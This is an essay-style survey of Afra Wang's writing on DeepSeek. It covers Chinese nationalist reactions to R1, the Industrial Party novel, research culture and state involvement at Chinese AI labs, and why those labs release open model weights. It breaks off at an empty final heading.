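# Afra Wang on DeepSeek and the culture of Chinese AI labs

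## Afra Wang and the Chinese reception of DeepSeek

Afra Wang is a bilingual writer who covers the technology cultures of China and Silicon Valley. She began writing about DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, in early 2025, after the release of its R1 model set off a fall in American technology shares. Her essays on the company and its rivals deal mostly with what Chinese engineers believe they are building, why they give it away, and how seriously they take the prospect of a machine more capable than people.

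Wang writes the newsletter Concurrent and co-hosts CyberPink (疲惫娇娃), a Chinese-language podcast about popular culture. She has published essays in magazines including WIRED and Asterisk. She worked in AI, media and cryptocurrency in Silicon Valley for five years, according to *Afra Wang*, her fellow profile at the Roots of Progress Institute. Big Think's *Afra Wang* lists a winter fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an AI policy research organisation.

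In January 2026 the podcaster Kaiser Kuo (2026), in *Afra Wang on "The Morning Star of Lingao"*, asked Wang about moving between the two cultures. She said she is native in Chinese and also feels native in the English of Silicon Valley, and that she wants to bring the ideas behind Chinese technology into Western debate. She told Kuo that she is not a technologist and is "really sensitive to vibes". She is a good witness to vocabulary and mood, but she depends on insiders for information about a company's inner workings.

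### DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng and R1

DeepSeek came out of High-Flyer (幻方), a quantitative hedge fund, which trades using mathematical models. Liang Wenfeng led the fund and then founded the AI company. High-Flyer's assets passed 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) in August 2021, which put it among China's four best-known quantitative funds, according to the news magazine Xinmin Weekly (2025). In May 2023 the fund named its new AI organisation DeepSeek and said it would pursue real human-level AI, as Yu reported at the time in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). By then, start-ups were already changing course or retreating as large companies entered the field.

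That goal is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans in general. Writers often don't distinguish between the two, and Wang sometimes says AGI when she means superintelligence.

DeepSeek first attracted attention in China. Its V2 model started a price war among Chinese AI companies in May 2024, and V3 followed in December with a 53-page technical report. Xinmin Weekly compared V3's stated training cost of $5.576 million with $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the comparison spread worldwide. DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run, not the earlier research and trial runs.

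DeepSeek released R1 with open weights on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. When the weights are open, anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and modify it, though the developer often keeps the training data private. Many people, including Wang, call this "open source".

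Investors, who had assumed that the best AI would keep requiring vast numbers of expensive chips, sold shares on 27 January, two days before Chinese New Year. The Nasdaq fell 3%, according to *DeepSeek isn't China's only new AI model* (Lim, 2025), and the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%, losing $593 billion in market value by the Taiwan FactCheck Center's figures. DeepSeek had been almost unknown and was now world news, but its founder, Liang, said nothing in public. He had given only two media interviews, both to the Chinese outlet Waves, according to Fidelity's news report from that week, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*.

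### "DeepSeek and Destiny"

Wang's *DeepSeek and Destiny* describes what filled that silence. The guest essay appeared in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, in early 2025, about a month after the holiday. It opens by contrasting American alarm with Chinese playfulness. Donald Trump had called DeepSeek "a wake-up call", while on Chinese social media, by Wang's account, the most popular use of the chatbot was fortune-telling. Users asked it to read their Ba Zi, a chart drawn from the time of a person's birth, and posted the results under a tag that translates as "AI mysticism". The discussion then turned to the country's fortune.

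The word for this is *guoyun* (国运), which combines *guo*, nation or state, with *yun*, fate or fortune. It comes from an old cosmology in which a state's destiny followed the patterns of the heavens and the rise and fall of dynasties. Wang associated the word with costume dramas about imperial China until it began appearing in her feed.

She traces the DeepSeek version to Feng Ji, creator of the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, who called the company's work a "national destiny-level technological achievement". ChinaTalk, in a separate survey of Chinese reactions, translated the remark as an achievement "that shapes our national destiny". The two translations differ noticeably in meaning, because "destiny-level" reads as a rating of the highest importance, which a person can give without believing anything about the heavens. Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the security company Qihoo 360, then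 put DeepSeek in a Chinese "AI Avengers Team", and newspapers asked in headlines whether the company could change the nation's fate.

Other good news arrived in the same weeks. The animated film *Nezha 2* broke box-office records, Americans facing a ban on TikTok moved to the Chinese app Xiaohongshu, and robots from the company Unitree performed in the televised New Year gala. Wang treats DeepSeek as part of a general elation.

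The word guoyun also appeared in official language. Xi Jinping told the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2018 that reform "concerns national destiny", and Wang quotes a 2024 *People's Daily* article that describes cultural confidence in the same terms. She sees this as a careful blend of old concepts and modern government, with the superstition removed. This official use also weakens the idea that the word was suddenly revived when people wrote about it in January 2025, because Xi had applied it to science policy nearly seven years earlier.

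Wang thinks it a mistake to dismiss talk of guoyun as superstition or propaganda, and she first attributes its popularity to the pandemic. She argues that the lockdowns of China's Zero COVID policy left a collective trauma and that many people wanted to leave the country. Yet after the lockdowns, in her account, ordinary citizens looked for reassurance in a familiar story of present troubles leading to eventual triumph. "It's therapeutic," Wang writes. She bases this on her own experience of those years and the tone of what she was reading. The explanation is plausible but unproven, since a run of good news would produce cheerful posts even in a country without such trauma. To separate the two explanations, one would need to know whether the people hit hardest by lockdown were the most drawn to guoyun, and Wang's essay offers no evidence from them on this.

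Wang then compares "national rejuvenation", the Chinese leadership's name for its central goal, with two American founding myths. Manifest Destiny was the nineteenth-century belief that Americans were meant to spread across their continent, and the Frontier Thesis was the claim that doing so had formed the national character. She treats all three as stories from which people draw confidence. They share a sense of being exceptional, but Manifest Destiny was about gaining something new, while rejuvenation is about regaining a position the Chinese once held.

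Her second explanation, which follows from that lost position, is the "century of humiliation". This is the Chinese name for the period from the end of the First Opium War in 1842 to the end of the civil war in 1949, when foreign powers repeatedly defeated China and took territory and legal privileges. Wang argues that American chip controls, tariffs and investigations of Chinese scientists revive this humiliation, and that decades of being called copycats have added to it, so each technical success counts as vindication. She cites the missile scientist Qian Xuesen and the rice breeder Yuan Longping, whom Chinese schoolbooks present as men who restored the nation's standing, and quotes the technology writer Kevin Xu on engineers who share their code to win foreign approval.

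The state also teaches this sense of national humiliation, however. The Center for Strategic Translation's edition of *A Study of the "Industrial Party" and the "Sentimental Party"* notes that the Communist Party has schoolchildren chant "never forget national humiliation" and draws legitimacy from the story. People can sincerely hold a feeling that the state has taught them. *Mapping Chinese Digital Nationalism*, a review of 71 studies by Zhang, Dumitrica and Jansz, similarly concludes that what ordinary users write online generally reinforces official nationalism, or that the state co-opts it. Wang is right that guoyun was more than propaganda, but her essay gives no way to judge how much more.

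### The statement Liang never made

On New Year's Eve a fake reply to all this began to circulate under Liang's name, and many readers believed it was real and shared it. Its unknown author wrote that DeepSeek had only added "a few more screws" to the edifice of Chinese language models, and that the real national destiny lay in "a group of stubborn fools using code as bricks". Wang notes that the reply was modest, with none of the "wolf warrior" bluster of combative Chinese nationalism, and concludes that it expressed values people hoped their technologists would hold.

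This is the most original observation in the essay. It makes good use of what a false document reveals about the people who shared it, though the document is worthless as evidence about Liang. A fabrication in Russia supports her point, since it also gave its audience the Liang they wanted. According to KFGO, a Russian satirical site ran an invented interview in which Liang praised Soviet programmers and credited them with DeepSeek's code, and state television reported it as real.

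Hopes for Chinese engineers are less able to explain another forgery. A letter to Nvidia's staff, supposedly by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spread on messaging apps from 28 January. The Taiwan FactCheck Center confirmed with Nvidia that it was fake. The forger compares the collapse of Nvidia's share price to a gust of mountain wind on a long journey, in a stoic, uplifting tone much like that of the text falsely attributed to Liang. If readers were just as ready to forward noble sentiments from the head of an American company that DeepSeek had hurt, then the genre itself was part of the appeal, and hopes for Chinese engineers explain only the rest.

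People were certainly curious about Liang himself. Wang reports that feng shui masters inspected his family home in Zhanjiang, Guangdong province, and The Asia Business Daily's *"Proud" "Warmly Welcomed"... Chaos at the Place Visited by 40-Year-Old Deepseek Founder* confirms that crowds came, describing a red banner and tourists taking photographs. Documents of doubtful authenticity have continued to appear, including a transcript of a four-hour private meeting with investors. The copy at Gelonghui carries a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it.

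### The Industrial Party and *The Morning Star of Lingao*

Wang uses a novel and the movement around it to show what the wish for vindication looks like in fiction. The movement, known as the Industrial Party (工业党), is a current of online opinion with no members or organisation. It began on message boards in the 2000s, where young men trained in science and engineering argued about weapons, infrastructure and economic policy. According to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Industrial Party*, the movement's commentators include both communists and democrats. They all believe that such political choices are technical questions, and that technological progress is the only objective measure of a society.

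The name comes from a 2011 essay by the nationalist writer Wang Xiaodong, who divided his countrymen into a party of industry and a "sentimental party" that wastes its time on art and rhetoric. He argued that real strength lay in steel, copper wire and the engineers who make them. The essay's best-known line is "Let the Americans sing and dance while we smelt our iron," as translated by the Center for Strategic Translation.

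*The Morning Star of Lingao* (临高启明), which "DeepSeek and Destiny" calls *Illumine Linga* and other translators *Illumine Lingao*, expresses this outlook in fiction. Modern Chinese people travel back to the last decades of the Ming dynasty with machines and technical knowledge. They industrialise the island of Hainan, then Guangdong, and ultimately aim for global dominance. Wang wrote about the book again in a January 2026 WIRED article, "You've Never Heard of China's Greatest Sci-Fi Novel", and explained its origins in the Made in China Journal podcast episode *Dancing in China's Digital Space*. In 2006 someone on a military forum asked what readers would do if they could take modern knowledge and equipment back to the Ming. The answers grew into a still unfinished novel by almost 500 people, with some 1,400 derivative works. Its heyday was the 2010s, when, according to Wang, many of its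 writers built bridges and railways by day and wrote at night. Long stretches read like a manual, with instructions for making concrete, bricks or penicillin from scratch.

WIRED's title was a joke. Wang told Kuo that the book is "so poorly written" that she does not like reading it, and she called it semi-misogynist. She is interested in its energy, the belief that competence can rescue a country from its own history. In a footnote to "DeepSeek and Destiny", she concedes that some Chinese readers find the novel embarrassingly nationalistic or simplistic, and that much of the country's tech community has never heard of it or is sceptical of it. She told Kuo that its readers are a niche group, though an elite one of technologists. She came across it through Chinese cryptocurrency enthusiasts, who admired it as an experiment in organising without a leader.

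DeepSeek is also an odd hero for the Industrial Party. The movement favours heavy industry over software, and Wang Xiaodong asks in his essay what there is to admire in American finance, whereas DeepSeek is a software company funded by a hedge fund. Xu's word for the zeal of open-source engineers, *qinghuai* (情怀), is also the one Wang Xiaodong used to label the sentimental camp. An engineer could still be drawn to both the Industrial Party's ideas and open-source zeal, but Afra Wang uses the novel to illustrate a mentality, and she names nobody at DeepSeek who has read it.

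### How far the mood reached

In a comment on Wang's essay, a reader living in China objected that the "national vibe shift" in its subtitle might not extend beyond tech circles. The reader had seen very little new optimism in daily life, but acknowledged seeing only a small part of a large country. The reader also pointed to an interview with Xu Jilin, who describes young people as indifferent to grand theories and occupied with practical matters. The reader thought slower growth had lowered young people's expectations.

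Surveys that reach beyond tech circles seem at first to support Wang. Fortune (2026) reported an Edelman poll in which 87% of Chinese respondents said they trust AI. Qian (2026), in *Boarding China's Last Bus*, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents considered AI more beneficial than harmful, against less than 45% of Americans. But Qian doubts that this is enthusiasm. She argues that the mass layoffs of the 1990s taught Chinese society that the only permissible response to an upheaval is to get on board, so fear of being left behind can look just like optimism from outside. Youth unemployment is near 17%. The polls also measure attitudes to AI, and people may trust a chatbot without having any view on the nation's fate.

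Wang's later remarks are closer to the reader's position. She told Kuo in 2026 that a decade earlier, people admired those who strained for promotion and money. The mainstream mood now, she said, is to "lay flat", doing as little for a demanding boss as one can without being fired, and she called China "a postindustrial party society". This is hard to reconcile with the earnest faith she described among ordinary citizens a year earlier. The most likely explanation is that the New Year elation was genuine but short, and strongest among people who already cared about technology.

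Social media posts are a suitable source for studying this mood, since people expressed it largely through them. Posts can show which words people used, who used them first and which forgeries people believed, but they cannot show how common the mood was, because people who felt nothing about DeepSeek did not post about it. In China, posts also show only what people thought was safe to write, and Wang notes that Chinese users are nervous about discussing politics online. This weakness is common in the field. Zhang and colleagues found that close readings of online texts from a single case dominate research on the subject.

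The posts reveal almost nothing about DeepSeek as a workplace, since its staff did not write them. The guoyun talk of 2025 cannot have inspired the project, because High-Flyer announced its pursuit of human-level AI in May 2023, twenty months before Feng Ji's remark. National purpose may still have played a part, and Liang's own words are better evidence of that than the posts. Xinmin Weekly quotes him as saying, with no reference to heaven or dynasties, that China needs someone to stand at the technological frontier.

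## Research culture at DeepSeek and other Chinese labs

Wang's fullest account of how Chinese AI labs work comes from an engineer she calls H. They met in Shenzhen in 2025, while she was touring China with several American technology writers, and she later questioned him on a three-hour call. *Topology of "China AI"* (2025) presents the conversation as a dialogue, but Wang spent hours editing, restructuring and researching it, and asks readers to treat it as an edited article rather than a transcript.

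H leads an open-source project at one of China's largest technology companies and cannot disclose its name or his own. He studied in California, has spent ten years in Chinese tech and follows the same online arguments as engineers in San Francisco. But he does not work at DeepSeek, and he gives no source for most of what he says about Liang. Wang also puts several of her own theories to him, and he usually agrees, which is weaker evidence than the points he raises himself.

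### Seven circles

Wang and H use "topology" to mean the pattern of connections through which people in AI find money, chips and colleagues. H says that in China a brilliant idea does not lead smoothly to resources, so people work through circles of acquaintances, of which he counts seven.

| Circle | H's examples | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and national laboratories | China Computer Federation | Computing power, student developers |
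| Large technology companies | Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance | An ecosystem around each company's models |
| Industry bodies, many of them state-led | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Standards, certification, cooperation |
| Large research institutes | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Peng Cheng Lab | Research, including government projects |
| Open-source foundations | OpenAtom, Linux Foundation | Shared projects and events |
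| Start-ups and their investors | Zhipu, Moonshot, ModelBest | Funding and investors' contacts |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek alone | H says only that it is unconventional |

The circles overlap because some people belong to more than one. H compares American industry to arrows that quickly converge. He says Jensen Huang of Nvidia knows which software partners a new chip will need without a day of meetings. Chinese companies, he says, are more varied but slower to coordinate, so officials have to mediate to get them to agree on a direction.

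H expects the side with more varied companies to win a long race. He compares Chinese companies to a wolf pack, and says the United States has only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff move in the same small circle and come to think alike. He cites electric cars as a precedent, since BYD competes with NIO, XPeng, Li Auto and dozens of others, while Tesla still has no stable American rival.

Liang apparently thinks the same crowd of companies is wasteful. The Low Down (2026) published extracts from an unconfirmed transcript of his meeting with investors. In it he says that far too many Chinese companies are building foundation models, which spreads resources thin, and that only three or four will remain in real competition. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* that DeepSeek suspended a funding round after the text spread, so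 the transcript is probably genuine in substance.

Such a cull has happened before in China, in ride-hailing. In Wang's *China OS vs. America OS (2026 version)*, a conversation with two Bay Area investors, Du Lei recalls that the two leading companies merged in February 2015 and had absorbed Uber's Chinese business by August 2016. Du expects similar pressure in AI, but not a single winner, because AI serves dozens of industries. If Du and Liang are right, the wolf pack is a passing stage in Chinese AI, and H's comparison with America will hold for only a few years.

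### The workforce below the waterline

H thinks Americans' most basic mistake is looking only at the famous teams, even more basic than assuming that Chinese labs steal their ideas. He says DeepSeek's algorithm group and the core team behind Alibaba's Qwen models have perhaps 100 to 200 people each, much like their American counterparts. He sees the difference in the people who lay fibre, build data centres and run networks. He says Elon Musk has to supervise the construction of a computing cluster in Texas himself, while a Chinese boss can leave it to specialists. Wang connects this with an argument by the writers Dan Wang and Arthur Kroeber, who attribute China's industrial success first to "deep infrastructure" such as power grids, then to 70 million skilled industrial workers, and only last to entrepreneurs.

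This explains how China can build and power data centres quickly, but it does not provide the advanced chips they need. It also cannot explain why DeepSeek in particular did well, because every Chinese lab can draw on the same workforce. The labs seem to give it little thought. Wang visited almost all the major ones in spring 2026, and she writes in *Mandate of AI* (2026) that hardly anyone mentioned electricity or the depth of Chinese talent. People talked instead about wanting Nvidia chips, and one founder told her that "the best talents are still running away from China".

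### Founders, books and bloodlines

H says most founders in both countries are businesspeople looking for an opportunity, but he sees a small new group in China driven by a technical mission. He names Liang and Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree. When Afra Wang suggested He Xiaopeng of XPeng, who talks fervently about flying cars, H disagreed. H considers him an internet entrepreneur who moved into cars because they were the next big market.

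Wang Xingxing is an awkward example. After visiting Unitree, Afra Wang wrote that he tells every interviewer he builds humanoid robots because it makes money. He may be modest, or careful in front of visitors, but he does not claim a mission. H's distinction works better if it concerns expertise, since H also describes the newcomers as specialists in their fields. Liang fits that description despite his hedge fund. He studied AI at Zhejiang University, and according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of his 2024 interview with Waves, he still spent his days reading papers, writing code and joining group discussions.

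The older founders' tastes are easier to document. In *The China Tech Canon*, Wang describes how *Fire in the Valley*, a history of the first personal-computer companies, kept Lei Jun, who later founded Xiaomi, awake at university in 1987. Wang Xing of the delivery company Meituan often cites the investor Peter Thiel. Many companies with large sales forces also use Mao's *Selected Works* as a tactical manual, for example by winning customers in smaller cities before competing in the biggest ones. Wang adds a "grey canon" of Confucius, Laozi and the Legalist Han Feizi, which she thinks still shapes how Chinese companies handle authority. Much of the shared vocabulary comes from fiction. Alibaba's employees took nicknames from Jin Yong's martial-arts novels, and executives borrow phrases such as "dark forest law" from Liu Cixin's *Three-Body Problem*.

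Wang acknowledges that founders name books partly for show. Chinese editions of American technology books sometimes carry four or five forewords by entrepreneurs who want to seem part of Silicon Valley's conversation. Her essay does not mention Liang, but it cites one of the newer AI founders, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, who credits the physicist David Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* with forming his thinking about language models. One example is not enough to show that H's new generation reads differently from the old one.

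Researchers' academic lineage may matter more than what they read. In the 2026 conversation, Wang brings up the factions in Beijing's AI circles, where a person's university, doctoral adviser and patron affect their access to chips and capital. Du calls this "bloodline politics" and considers Silicon Valley much the same. He estimates that only a few hundred people in the world have trained a model on ten thousand chips, and that most of them have taught or worked with one another. Chinese engineers compare the skill to *liandan* (炼丹), the alchemist's refining of elixirs. Investors cannot judge who has this skill, so they rely on pedigree, and the people they back gain the experience that attracts further investment.

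DeepSeek broke with part of this pattern. Liang told Waves that nobody on the team behind V2 had returned from overseas, and that he hired mostly new graduates, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and people a few years out of university. These hires still came from top universities.

### DeepSeek as an outlier

Wang believes that DeepSeek should not be analysed as a product of the Chinese system. She discussed this with an AI professor in Shanghai, and she calls the company an outlier whose path nobody can repeat. She says a trading firm "suddenly hoarded massive GPU resources" (GPUs are the chips used to train AI), worked in extreme scarcity and then succeeded through "pure resource overwhelming". Her claims of scarcity and overwhelming resources contradict each other unless she is measuring DeepSeek against different rivals.

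DeepSeek was rich by the standards of Chinese start-ups. High-Flyer had 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and Waves described it as the only company outside big tech with such a reserve. Dylan Patel, an outside analyst, guessed that DeepSeek could use more than 50,000 of the newer Hopper chips. The word "suddenly" seems wrong, because the United States restricted exports of the A100 to China in 2022, so High-Flyer had probably bought its stock before it founded DeepSeek.

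Liang told Waves that the problem was the bans on advanced chips, never money. He estimated that Chinese labs needed about four times as much computing power as American labs for the same result, because weaker model design and training methods doubled the requirement and less efficient use of data doubled it again.

DeepSeek had enough chips to attempt serious research but too few to use carelessly, so "pure resource overwhelming" is the less convincing half of Wang's description. Alibaba and ByteDance also had resources, but DeepSeek's V2 stood out for its design. It used multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model stores about the text it has already processed and cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual method's.

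According to the Beijing news site 36Kr, translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), other Chinese labs have changed their management under the influence of DeepSeek's flat hierarchy, young staff and open research culture. The unusual part of DeepSeek was its funding, which came from a hedge fund willing to pay for years of research without a product.

### Sparse computation

H told Wang that Liang was perhaps the only person in the whole Chinese industry he could identify as genuinely committed to AGI, which Wang had just said she used to mean superintelligence. He said Liang's belief rests on a technical conviction that "AGI's essence must be sparse architecture". In H's account, the brain learns and reasons on very little energy because it works sparsely, so a machine as efficient as a person would also have to use only a small part of itself at any moment.

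DeepSeek does this mainly through a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word). Much of a mixture-of-experts model consists of many smaller networks, called experts. For each token, a component called a router selects a few experts, and the rest are not used.

V4-Pro, the larger version of the model DeepSeek released in April 2026, reportedly has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, or about 3%, are active for any one token. At roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, it performs about 98 billion operations per token, roughly one thirty-third of the 3.2 trillion a dense model of the same size would perform. The operator must still keep all 1.6 trillion parameters in memory, because the next token may need different experts.

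H also counts low-bit quantisation as sparse computation, though it reduces the work in every calculation rather than skipping some. It does this by storing each number with fewer bits.

He is also wrong that mixture of experts originated at DeepMind. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton published the idea in 1991, nineteen years before DeepMind existed. Google made it work at scale before DeepSeek did. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google applied it to large language models in 2017, and Google's Switch Transformer had about 1.6 trillion parameters in 2021, as many as V4-Pro. DeepSeek's achievement was a cheaper version, which helped it set the prices that began the 2024 price war.

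Liang's statements in two long conversations give little support to the idea that he derives AGI from sparsity. When Waves asked for his roadmap in 2024, he named three bets: mathematics and code, models that handle images and sound as well as text, and natural language itself. He added that opinions differed within the company. He explained new architectures as a way to get a stronger model from limited resources, so sparsity looks more like a way to economise than a theory of intelligence. In the 2026 meeting, as summarised in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he emphasised models that keep learning after training, and admitted that nobody at DeepSeek yet knew how to build them. H may have heard something different in private.

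### The state's part

H rejects the idea that Beijing discovered AI after R1. He says ministries already had departments responsible for each sector, which regularly collected companies' opinions, and AI policy was well advanced. Several leading professors had told him they despaired of closing the gap in software, but DeepSeek changed the mood by persuading people that it was possible.

Wang had heard that ministries directly oversee companies such as DeepSeek. "If true, it's actually normal," H replied, explaining that any leading company has channels to the central government. He said that the propaganda department of Hangzhou's Communist Party committee must approve DeepSeek's external communications because the company is headquartered there. He saw this more as a city holding on to a prized company than as central control.

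H names no source for the claim about Hangzhou, and Wang does not confirm it. He also said that Guangdong province sent representatives to Liang's hometown to ask why he had not founded his company there. Wang says in a footnote that she could not verify this story and kept it as an example of the industry's rumours. The Hangzhou claim deserves the same caution. DeepSeek's silence in January 2025 would fit such a rule, but Liang had avoided publicity for years before that.

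There is better evidence for the competition between cities. Du says local governments act much like Silicon Valley's big venture funds. They provide computing subsidies and access to public data, and expect companies to register and pay taxes locally in return. H stresses the governments' restraint, quoting the view among officials that controlling an industry too tightly kills it.

The labs face more political pressure over chips. One founder told Wang that his company was required to buy Huawei chips but did not use them. Liang reportedly told investors that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 processors, and that DeepSeek bought them mainly to support domestic hardware, since it could obtain "some noncompliant chips" elsewhere. 36Kr reported that DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025 while adapting to different chips. According to ChinaTalk, the political expectation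 that DeepSeek would prove the worth of Chinese hardware probably contributed.

Beijing has supplied little of DeepSeek's money. The company's first outside round raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), according to figures that Sinocism (2026) translated in July. Liang put in 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund contributed 1 billion, or about 2%. These figures contradict *Mandate of AI*, in which Wang named the state's semiconductor fund as the round's lead investor.

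### Working at DeepSeek

Liang described DeepSeek to Waves as "entirely bottom-up". It had no separate departments, and anyone with an idea could use the training cluster without approval. Multi-head latent attention began with one young researcher's interest in alternatives to the standard design. The company then formed a team, which spent months getting the idea to work. Liang said management does allocate resources to an idea once it shows promise.

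Two years later, Liang gave much the same account to investors whose money he wanted. Royle (2026), in *Despite China's 996 culture...*, quotes him as saying that staff generally work no overtime and have no performance targets, and that assigned work should fill no more than half their time. This contrasts sharply with "996", the Chinese tech practice of working from nine to nine, six days a week. Royle describes the meeting as a session with staff, but ChinaTalk and Sinocism both say the audience was investors.

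But in the same meeting Liang reportedly said that half his core researchers were labelling data, because DeepSeek could not afford as much high-quality annotation as American labs buy. It is hard to imagine that they chose this work out of curiosity. An insider also told 36Kr that opinions on training diverged in 2025, and that Liang made demands his staff struggled to reconcile in practice. The research team has only two levels, Liang and everyone else, so researchers who disagree with him have nobody in between.

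Several researchers have left DeepSeek. Luo Fuli went to Xiaomi in November 2025 to run its MiMo lab, Wang Bingxuan joined Tencent soon afterwards, and Ruan Chong became chief scientist of a self-driving company in January 2026. Guo Daya, a core author of R1, moved to ByteDance in April. The relaxed workplace did not keep them, though labindex's *DeepSeek Before V4* notes that more people stayed than left. In *DeepSeek无人创业* ("Nobody from DeepSeek Starts a Company"), Feng Yuchen (冯雨晨, 2026) judges from the contributor lists on DeepSeek's papers that core researchers did not leave at an especially high rate. Most of those who left joined other companies or returned to universities. Feng attributes the lack of start-ups partly to DeepSeek's flat structure, which produces few managers well known enough for investors to back.

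Departures were also a reason DeepSeek took outside money. In 2024 Liang said he had no plans to raise any, but according to 36Kr, by April 2026 DeepSeek needed funds to train larger models and to recruit and retain researchers. He reportedly refused one large company's demand for a 20% stake and tightened his hold on the company by providing two-fifths of the first round himself (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

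DeepSeek's second funding round, suspended in July, had closed by mid-November at a valuation above 500 billion yuan. Feng Yuchen writes that the company still has only a few hundred employees, that important and long-serving staff hold valuable stock options, and that news of departures has almost stopped. Liang had told investors that keeping the team together was a core interest on which he would not compromise, and those investors now have good reason not to poach from it. The culture he described in 2024 may be intact, but the drop in reported departures is weak evidence for it, because employees with such valuable options would be slow to leave even if they disliked working there.

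## Why Chinese labs publish their model weights

DeepSeek's investors have funded a company that gives away its main product, and many of its Chinese rivals also release open weights. In her first essay on DeepSeek, Wang points to engineers' wish for respect as an explanation. The investors she interviewed in 2026 describe openness as a way for weaker companies to catch up with stronger ones.

### The wish for respect

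The first explanation comes from Kevin Xu, whom Wang quotes at length in "DeepSeek and Destiny". Xu says Chinese engineers are thrilled when a foreign company, above all one in Silicon Valley, uses their free software. They will fix bugs day and night without pay, "all for the validation and approval". He says they know that many in the West assume everything in China is stolen, and that Chinese firms have used a great deal of free foreign software. They want to make something good enough for foreign firms to use in return. Xu rejects the theories that DeepSeek published its work as a political statement or to help its hedge fund bet against Nvidia. Wang goes further and presents sharing code as an attempt to heal a wound in the national psyche.

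Liang gave a related reason six months before R1. In the translated Waves interview, he called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing to it earns respect. He was thinking partly of his own staff, since researchers feel accomplished when others follow their work and are drawn to companies that publish. He also said that China had mostly not taken part in thirty years of innovation in computing and should now contribute instead of freeriding. Like Xu's engineers, he thinks the old criticism was partly true.

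Lily Ottinger, a ChinaTalk writer who visited several Chinese labs, said in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that researchers there told her openness is "in our blood". They had learned from open-source software before the AI boom and wanted to give something back, a motive that doesn't depend on Western disdain.

H, who leads an open-source project, is less romantic. He told Wang in *Topology of "China AI"* that open source "requires education in China", while in America it is as natural as air and water. He confirmed that this was true even of graduates from the best universities. Ottinger's researchers may be unusually committed, since they work at the leading labs. H also says Chinese teams announce their results on X because people there will contradict them, whereas in China hardly anyone dares to criticise a senior figure in public.

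These accounts explain why engineers want to publish, but Xu's examples are databases and similar tools, which engineers can maintain in their spare time. A large model costs millions of dollars to train, and the company's owners, who decide whether to give it away, need their own reasons for doing so.

### A challenger's strategy

Hua Han, an angel investor and one of Wang's guests in *China OS vs. America OS (2026 version)*, says open models are one of the best tools a challenger has because they build its reputation, market share and trust among users. Chinese companies had similarly used open-source software such as Linux to catch up with Western suppliers. Hua Han adds that most of the Chinese companies releasing open models never opened their best ones. MiniMax and Zhipu have closed models as well as open ones, and many companies sell their strongest models only as a service to businesses.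 A company's own team also finishes tuning a model three to six months before outside developers do, so customers still have a reason to buy from the company.

Du Lei describes shorter-term motives. For about six months after DeepSeek's breakthrough, he says, Chinese companies chased benchmark rankings with an "Olympic gold medal" mentality. Publishing also raised the standing of researchers and lab directors. Local governments then offered computing subsidies and training budgets that favoured open source, and companies saw no reason to refuse them. Du doubts that companies can keep publishing if they see no return in three to five years.

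Wang says AI safety researchers in London worry that countries such as Britain and Singapore are building their national AI systems on Chinese models, and that China could one day exploit this dependence. She tells them they are partly right, because Chinese local governments do subsidise open models on a large scale. But she says the companies want profits and will drop open source as soon as it stops working for them. Hua Han also thinks people attribute far too much to a single government master plan.

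This account fits MiniMax and Zhipu better than DeepSeek. Liang told Waves that closed source gives only a temporary advantage, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team. He wanted other companies to build products on its models so that DeepSeek could concentrate on research. He said the company lost nothing by publishing and would not switch to closed source. This is also a competitive argument, but it was easier to make while High-Flyer was funding DeepSeek.

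### What Tencent did with DeepSeek's weights

Other companies quickly took up Liang's offer. Wang describes the largest case in *DeepSeek and Tencent Bundle* (2025). Within weeks of R1's release, Tencent said it would put DeepSeek's models into more than ten of its cloud products, and it began testing R1 in the search function of WeChat, its messaging app. According to Wang, most users soon reached DeepSeek through Tencent's chatbot, Yuanbao, because DeepSeek's own app kept crashing. Tencent also kept its own model. Fortune (2025) reported that selected Yuanbao users could choose between DeepSeek and Tencent's new reasoning model.

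Local governments also set up their own copies of DeepSeek's models. Wang cites Shenzhen's Futian district, which introduced 70 "AI civil servants" to process documents and do other routine work, though she suspects that some projects elsewhere were mostly for show. That February, Gao Wen of the Chinese Academy of Engineering had argued in the party journal *Qiushi* that developers liked DeepSeek because they could adapt its models without paying the full cost of training, according to China Policy.

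Wang thinks the state influenced how quickly Tencent adopted R1. She notes that Liang sat beside Tencent's founder, Ma Huateng, at Xi Jinping's meeting with business leaders, and reads the seating as a form of endorsement. But the open weights are enough to explain most of what happened. Tencent could run R1 on its own servers without DeepSeek's permission or encouragement from Beijing, and it had an obvious reason to add a popular model to its products. Official approval may have made cautious managers and local officials move faster.

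The episode also shows a drawback of openness. DeepSeek's model reached an app with 1.3 billion users, but they remained Tencent's customers. Tencent did later invest in DeepSeek, although the licence did not require it to pay anything.

### Whether open models pay

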